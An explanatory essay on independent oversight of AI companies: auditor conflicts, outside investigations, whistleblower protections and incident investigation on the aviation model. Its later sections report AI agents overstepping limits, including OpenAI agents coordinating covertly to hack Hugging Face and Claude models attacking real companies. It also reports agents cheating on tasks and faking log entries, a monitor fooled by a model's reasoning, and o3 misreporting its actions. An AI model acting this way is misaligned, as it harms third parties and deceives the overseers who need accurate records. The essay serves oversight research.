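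Disclosure is easier, but readers must still work out how much a conflict of interest matters. If they learn that an assessor used to work at OpenAI, they can't easily tell whether to trust the report less because of the assessor's loyalty to the company or more because of the assessor's expertise.

Goodfire has the most complicated commercial position of OpenAI's four assessors. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Goodfire is a startup backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz cites the same outlet's report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable without one.

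Goodfire could therefore gain from pleasing OpenAI, as a customer or a future buyer, while one of Goodfire's investors could gain if OpenAI looked bad. Turning down such a sum is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though a company may also refuse an offer because it expects a better one later. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it is reasonable for OpenAI to hire it to do so. But readers should treat what Goodfire publishes as the work of a supplier, and OpenAI makes this less clear by listing it as an assessor alongside METR and Transluce.

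### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The link between a harsh report and the auditor's income | Someone has to run the pool, and companies may try to control it |
| Random assignment | The reward for a reputation for leniency | It may send an auditor who lacks the right expertise |
| Public money | Dependence on companies and private donors | Taxpayers bear the cost, and the auditor depends on politicians |
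| Insurer-paid audits | The company's control over its auditor | Insurers mainly care about losses they would have to cover |
| Bans on shareholding | Personal profit from a favourable report | Former AI company employees must sell their shares or stay away |
| Fixed terms | The fear of dismissal | A poor auditor is harder to replace, and a good one eventually leaves |

AI companies could fairly easily pool their payments for audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a "moderate assurance" audit costs $1 million or more, so one audit for each of the six companies that made the December pledges would cost about $6 million or more in total. The companies could pay this into a fund and let someone else choose the auditors. But if the pool were voluntary, a company that disliked its auditor could stop contributing.

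Random assignment requires auditors who can do each other's work. OpenAI's assessors have different specialities, so a lottery among them might assign Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to interview staff about security. A public body could instead keep a list of qualified auditors for each type of work and draw from the relevant list. Companies could vet everyone on the list in advance, which would address their fear of revealing secrets to unfamiliar auditors. Some lists might contain only two or three names, but even a random draw between two would stop a company from choosing the more lenient one.

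Public money protects an auditor's income but doesn't give it access to any company. METR already receives some public money and still negotiates access like everyone else. Governments also have their own interests. A government that regards its AI companies as national champions, or uses their models in its armed forces, may not welcome an embarrassing report.

Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth, because they lose money when an auditor misses a danger. This has worked for some older technologies. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, became known for inspecting the boilers it insured. The AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI, hopes audits can play a similar role in AI. But insurance works best for accidents of limited size. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI would exceed any insurer's ability to pay, so an insurer would gain little by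 finding out how likely they are. It might also keep what it learns to itself, since knowing a client's risks helps it set prices.

Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a plant, but this didn't stop them from lying, because an auditor who left one plant still needed to please the next. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and AI evaluators certainly do. A term of several years would protect an evaluator best if the company couldn't end it early and the evaluator couldn't renew it. OpenAI's short pilots are far from this arrangement. Under it, METR could contest a redaction without worrying about its next invitation.

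Strict rules on shares and jobs could have the greatest drawbacks of any remedy, because so few people can do the work. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how companies train their models, so METR must compete with those companies for staff. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. But AI companies also pay their staff in shares, which a nonprofit can't match. Barnes and Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. A rule against hiring former AI company employees would exclude some of the people who know best where a company might hide a problem.

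Evaluators have more reason to be strict about present interests than past ones. They can reasonably require staff to sell their shares in a company before assessing it, and exclude anyone who can't sell. For former employees, a short cooling-off period and a ban on reviewing their own old projects would remove the worst conflicts without wasting their knowledge. Evaluators could pay new recruits during this period or assign them to a different company.

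These rules would do little about friendships or shared assumptions, and embedding evaluators in a company's offices will probably create more of both. Evaluation organizations could move embedded staff between companies every year or so, and have colleagues who never visit the company challenge their drafts. The mixed teams that Brundage wants would also help. An accountant or a former crash investigator may know less about neural networks, but is less likely to have friends at the company or to accept its view of which risks matter.

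## How can anyone investigate an AI company without its permission?

Journalists and independent researchers who never had a company's permission can't lose it by publishing a harsh report, and they don't need the company to approve a draft. However, they see much less than METR saw at Anthropic.

### Ways in

Outside investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence:

- Outside testing: the investigator uses a product as a customer would and records what it does. This can prove that a fault exists but seldom explains it.
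- Public records: when a government uses a system, freedom-of-information laws may oblige it to hand over contracts, results or even the software. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. A company that uses its own model privately leaves no such records.
- Leaked documents: these can reveal what a company knew or decided, but a reporter must establish that a document is genuine and still in force.
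- Human sources: insiders can explain a document and say where to look next. They can also be mistaken, or have a grudge.

Jeff Horwitz's 2025 reporting on Meta shows how testing a product and obtaining internal documents can work together. In April, he reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, even with accounts registered to minors. The newspaper had held hundreds of test conversations, which Meta dismissed as "manufactured". In August Horwitz, by then at Reuters, published details of an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report,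 and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

The tests alone didn't rule out that the chatbots were malfunctioning in unusual conditions. The rulebook made that explanation much less likely. But neither could show how often real children had such conversations, because that information was in Meta's logs.

### COMPAS

The best-known outside investigation of an algorithm is probably the one published in May 2016 by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. It examined COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Courts in several US states consult such scores when deciding on bail or sentences. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, kept the formula secret.

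Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and their colleagues at ProPublica investigated the scores without the formula, using Florida's public-records law to get the scores of more than 18,000 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County. They matched people scored before trial with court records by name and date of birth, then checked who had faced a new charge within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table gives the results for about 3,700 Black and 2,450 white defendants.

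| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who faced a new charge | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new charge, share with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new charge, share with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk label, share who faced a new charge | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not charged again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test. A judge could expect about six in ten defendants labeled higher-risk to face a new charge, whatever their race.

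Both sides had their sums right. Within months, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score can't generally be fair in both senses, and Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved a similar result. Chouldechova's version needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group who face a new charge, PPV the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be right, and FNR the share of people with a new charge whom the score had labelled low risk. The score then correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the fraction with no new charge, gives the false positive rate:

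FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a new score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. With p at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, the false positive rates would still be 45% and 28%. To equalise them, the designers would have to let the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups, except in extreme cases, such as a score whose higher-risk labels are always right.

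More data therefore couldn't settle the argument, which was about who should be harmed by mistakes. The measurements also have a weakness that neither side could remove, which is that new charges depend on what police do as well as on what defendants do. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, p is distorted.

ProPublica published its data and code, which let other people find its errors. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein discovered that it had applied the two-year limit inconsistently. This had inflated the overall share of people with a new charge from about 36% to 45%, so the first and last rows of the table are too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic couldn't find a mistake like this, because they don't have the data.

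The investigation had some effect on the courts. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but required a written warning that some studies had questioned how it classified minority defendants. But ProPublica could measure the errors only because a public agency held the scores and the courts recorded what happened next.

### Does exposure change what companies do?

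The best evidence that exposure changes companies' conduct comes from tests of facial analysis software. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial products from three companies could correctly identify the gender of each person in 1,270 photographs of African and European members of parliament. The products did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, and told them the results before publication.

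Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for their paper *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
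| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. In August, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were still making about as many errors as the named companies had made at the start. Publicity therefore probably caused a good part of the improvement, although the whole industry may also have been improving. The comparison doesn't prove this, because nobody chose at random which companies to name, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before.

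The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its product to them without improving it as much on other faces. A lower error rate did not address the objections of people who opposed any police use of facial analysis.

Publicity probably worked well here because the fault was a single number that outsiders could measure again. Meta's rulebook is harder to check. Reporters can test whether the company's chatbots still flirt with teenagers, but they can't see what the current rulebook permits unless someone leaks that version too.

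### Obstacles to outside testing

Companies' terms of service often forbid things that testers need to do, such as opening fake accounts, collecting data automatically or trying to bypass safeguards. In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986. Several who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that merely breaking a site's terms isn't a crime under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in another case in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. These changes reduced the risk of prison, but a company can still sue for breach of contract, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

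A company can also close a tester's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were collecting the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission publicly disputed that justification. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen, and then the two new accounts Southen opened to finish the work.

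Testers without a company's permission usually also have to pay for their queries, while METR gets its queries free. Few newsrooms could afford to test on METR's scale, although AI tools can help them read the results.

### Safe harbours and a right to data

A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise not to punish good-faith research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for work that follows reasonable rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

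The second promise is harder to keep, because somebody trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a researcher testing whether the model would provide them. If the company decides who counts as a researcher, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, vet applicants instead. This would be a small burden on companies and would have helped Southen. But a safe harbour protects only testing that people can already do, so it doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

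Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure, and will publish the results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, or what the company does about them. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the order by arguing that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

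This procedure has been fully available only since October 2025. A simpler part of Article 40 lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, study a platform's public data. The European Commission enforced this part in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research.

Most AI oversight falls outside these rules. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable access to models or data. They want lawmakers to add such access, at least for high-risk systems, and to extend access under the Digital Services Act to campaign groups and investigative journalists. They also note that Twitter became the most studied social network largely because its data used to be openly available, which shows how much research depends on access.

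Extending Article 40 to chatbots would be useful because researchers could investigate how often children have romantic conversations with them, which Horwitz couldn't find out. It would also give more people access to very private conversations, so the regulator's security checks would matter a lot. The extended article still wouldn't cover a company's unreleased models unless lawmakers also rewrote it to include products without users. For now, outsiders mostly depend on insiders to tell them about those models.

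### Thirty people who spoke up

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happens to whistleblowers, using 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable ones. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, come from 15 industries, and range from fraud to safety violations. Some percentages below are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear.

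At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and 20–30% lost their jobs unfairly. Four received death threats. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, although at least a third also had a grudge. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later exposed.

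An engineer at an AI company can't use these figures to judge how risky it would be to speak up. The lists contain only famous, successful cases, and retaliation may have helped make some of them famous. Beri and Baker think the sample probably understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity. Even if the sample were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The study is more useful for understanding how people came to speak out, because other research has also found that whistleblowers often have moral motives and turn to outsiders over time.

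Beri and Baker want governments to set up a whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. Their ten recommendations amount to this:

- Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and set penalties high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable.
- Ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous tips, and protect the office's computers so that nobody can steal the names.
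- Hire enough staff to sort good tips from bad ones.
- Publicise the office, earn potential whistleblowers' trust, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have a case.

The staffing recommendation is more important than it may seem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their tips lead to. In 2024, it received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort the tips.

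Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the penalty would require much larger penalties than AI laws now provide. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California's SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. Matching the value of Kokotajlo's shares would take a penalty of almost $7 million.

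### What the law protects

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing staff who report a violation of the act or a serious danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", though it doesn't pay whistleblowers. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the company's own compliance staff, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

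Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update anyone who files a report every month and give directors a summary every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). These updates make it harder for managers to suppress a warning. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

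The law has three large gaps. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be covered. Its threshold is also very high, since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. One argument for this limit is that a regulator can act on a secret without publishing it. But an employee who thinks the regulator isn't listening has no protected next step, and most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers eventually took a further step.

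Sayidali and colleagues prefer a bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. The lower threshold suits AI better, because an engineer who sees an early warning sign can rarely show that it would lead to 50 deaths.

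Even a good law can be hard to use, because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A court would have to work out the real reason, largely from records the company holds.

### The OpenAI dismissals

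On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A week later the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

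OpenAI responded that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI hasn't publicly described what any of them shared.

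The researchers give a different account of each case in their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak says that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason, without details and without putting anything in writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and never shared the company's intellectual property. He says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.
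- Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which Wang had permission to read for recruiting. Wang says she asked the IT department to end this access, opened a sensitive message by accident before it did so, and told the executive within minutes.

The early reports about confidential information and an outside organisation don't describe all three cases well. All three people also deny leaking details to The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. METR declined to comment.

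The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both could be partly right if a written rule existed but nobody followed it strictly in an emergency. The dated policies, the researchers' messages and evidence of whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by others would help settle this. Outsiders have seen none of these, so they can't yet say whether the dismissals were fair.

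Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. People who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may say as little as possible. This matters for the pilots OpenAI began in November, because assessors need staff to tell them what the documents leave out. The researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR or limit its access. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR, but not for the employee-level access Altman had promised.

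SB 53 would probably have done little to help Korbak, even if his account is correct. He says that talking to METR was part of his job, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. A clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which the three researchers request, would be a better remedy. OpenAI could publish a list of what staff may tell an evaluator freely, what needs approval and who can give it. The company said in an internal memo, which it shared with NPR, that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, so it has little reason to refuse.

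*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. In their letter, which had no legal force, they also asked him to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists.

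## Who investigates when an AI system causes harm?

A whistleblower can reveal that something went wrong, but finding out why usually takes a team of specialists with time and access to the original records. Aviation has had such teams for decades, and people who want outsiders to investigate AI incidents often use them as a model.

### How aviation does it

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates whether or not the airline agrees. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes safety rules and certifies aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions as well as the airline's. Its investigators can take the wreckage and flight recorders and demand documents and testimony. The airline and the manufacturer send engineers to help, because few others know the aircraft as well. But the NTSB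 runs the investigation, keeps out the companies' lawyers and insurers, and writes the conclusions itself.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones. Under international aviation rules, investigators should not apportion blame, and American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. The board publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't force anyone to adopt them, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any it receives.

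Aviation also has a separate system for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. Since 1976 the FAA has paid NASA to collect confidential reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty.

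The United States has tried to copy part of this system for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese break-in at Microsoft was severe. Microsoft had published a likely cause of the break-in, then told the board that this account was inaccurate. It corrected the account months later, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another attack.

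### METR's proposal

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR's spring study of four companies had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR would prefer that independent researchers lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

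The investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. They would ask whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes, asking whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

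METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. Similarly, the NTSB usually publishes a short preliminary report within weeks and its final report a year or more later.

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation the day after METR published its proposal. The table compares the access METR proposed, as The Decoder describes it, with the access METR reported having at OpenAI.

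| | Proposed | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and the agents' messages to one another |
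| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |

In six days, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

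They got this far partly because OpenAI let them come back. On the first visit, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI provided a much fuller one, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a less cooperative company could have refused to provide more than the first set.

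The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, most of them about the agents' behaviour. METR could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended or whether OpenAI had responded well. An air accident investigator who could examine the pilots but not the airline would miss many of the causes worth fixing. As in its spring study, METR made some judgment calls with companies' future cooperation in mind, whereas the NTSB does not need a company's invitation to investigate.

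### The Claude incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

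The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then entered a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

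Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The new explanation rests partly on experiments that no crash investigator could perform. Anthropic restarted the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the setting look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

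Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. It could not identify a single root cause in training. It also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

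The report is candid, and several of its findings embarrass Anthropic. But the company chose the experiments, judged how serious the results were, and changed its mind within six weeks, so there is good reason to want a second opinion.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and employees may tell it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree, though Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks ended on 4 November. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December, as its list of updates includes no such report, although the list omits some of its other work.

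On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, another METR document. They worked only from that report, without the wider access Anthropic had since promised. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions. Readers could easily mistake this review for the missing METR document, but it does not investigate the incidents.

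Other developers have had similar cases. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed one. In September, the Indian Express reported another at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Outside testers can also be involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An investigator would need to examine the institute's decisions as well as Anthropic's model, so the institute could hardly investigate the case itself.

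Researchers disagree about what causes such incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, objecting that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, thinks the incidents suggest a stubborn problem in the models, because agents at several companies chose routes their operators had not authorised. The Claude cases support both views. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents, but it also found in experiments that some models behaved much worse than others in similar conditions. Accidents commonly have several causes, and an investigator whose contract covers only the model's behaviour will tend to miss those that lie elsewhere.

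### Who has to be told

California and New York require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to a suitable public authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
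| Must anyone investigate the cause? | No, though the office must review the report | No |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is similar. The four Claude incidents probably fall outside both, since no injuries were reported and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The companies might therefore not have had to report some of the year's most informative failures.

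A short deadline also helps little if the company is slow to notice an incident, because the deadline is counted from when the company learns of it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The public may learn little from the reports that companies do file. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Secrecy may make companies more candid, as it does for pilots who report near misses to NASA, but NASA publishes the details of individual near misses so that others can learn from them.

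Without a dedicated investigator, courts and legislators have taken up the Hugging Face hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a legal group sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the chair, Josh Hawley, argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear.

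Lawsuits can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but they also give a company's lawyers reasons to keep engineers quiet. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to look for systemic failures in order to inform regulation, which is closer to what the NTSB does than to a lawsuit. METR's president told a U.S. Senate hearing that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A standing investigator could supply those facts without having to decide who was liable.

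### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The evidence of an AI incident is mostly logs on the company's computers, rather than wreckage that investigators can secure, and outsiders usually see copies that the company has selected. OpenAI attested that the transcripts METR saw were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself.

Agents may also tamper with the logs. METR found that about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts contained entries the agents had faked. All the fakes it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better fakes. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems. A company could also continuously send a tamper-evident copy of the logs to someone outside, or at least freeze all relevant records as soon as it suspects an incident.

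Investigators may not have access to the model. After the hack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept METR from testing whether the behaviour would recur. Companies also retrain and replace models every few months. Requiring them to preserve a sealed copy of any model involved in a serious incident, for investigators to run in isolation, would solve much of this problem at little cost.

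Even with the model, an investigator may not see the behaviour again. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000. At that rate, an investigator repeating the tests at random would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another such run. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two runs would give a 96% chance of seeing one. Investigators therefore need the exact circumstances more than a large budget. They also need to interpret the results carefully, because when they test a model in a simulation, any output identifying it as a simulation is correct.

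Investigators can reproduce a fault in an AI system without finding its cause. In 2025 Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop. Transluce showed the pattern across many conversations and suggested how training might have produced it, but couldn't check because it had no access to the training. Anthropic had that access for its own models and still found no single root cause. AI investigators may often have to recommend precautions without establishing causes as firmly as the NTSB usually can.

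The confidential system for reporting near misses would be easier to copy. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the hack. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time, it could have warned the partner that later supplied the other tests. No law required either company to share these early signs with its competitors. AI companies might accept a confidential reporting system more readily than an outside investigator, because they could give a useful warning about a badly isolated test without revealing how they trained the model.

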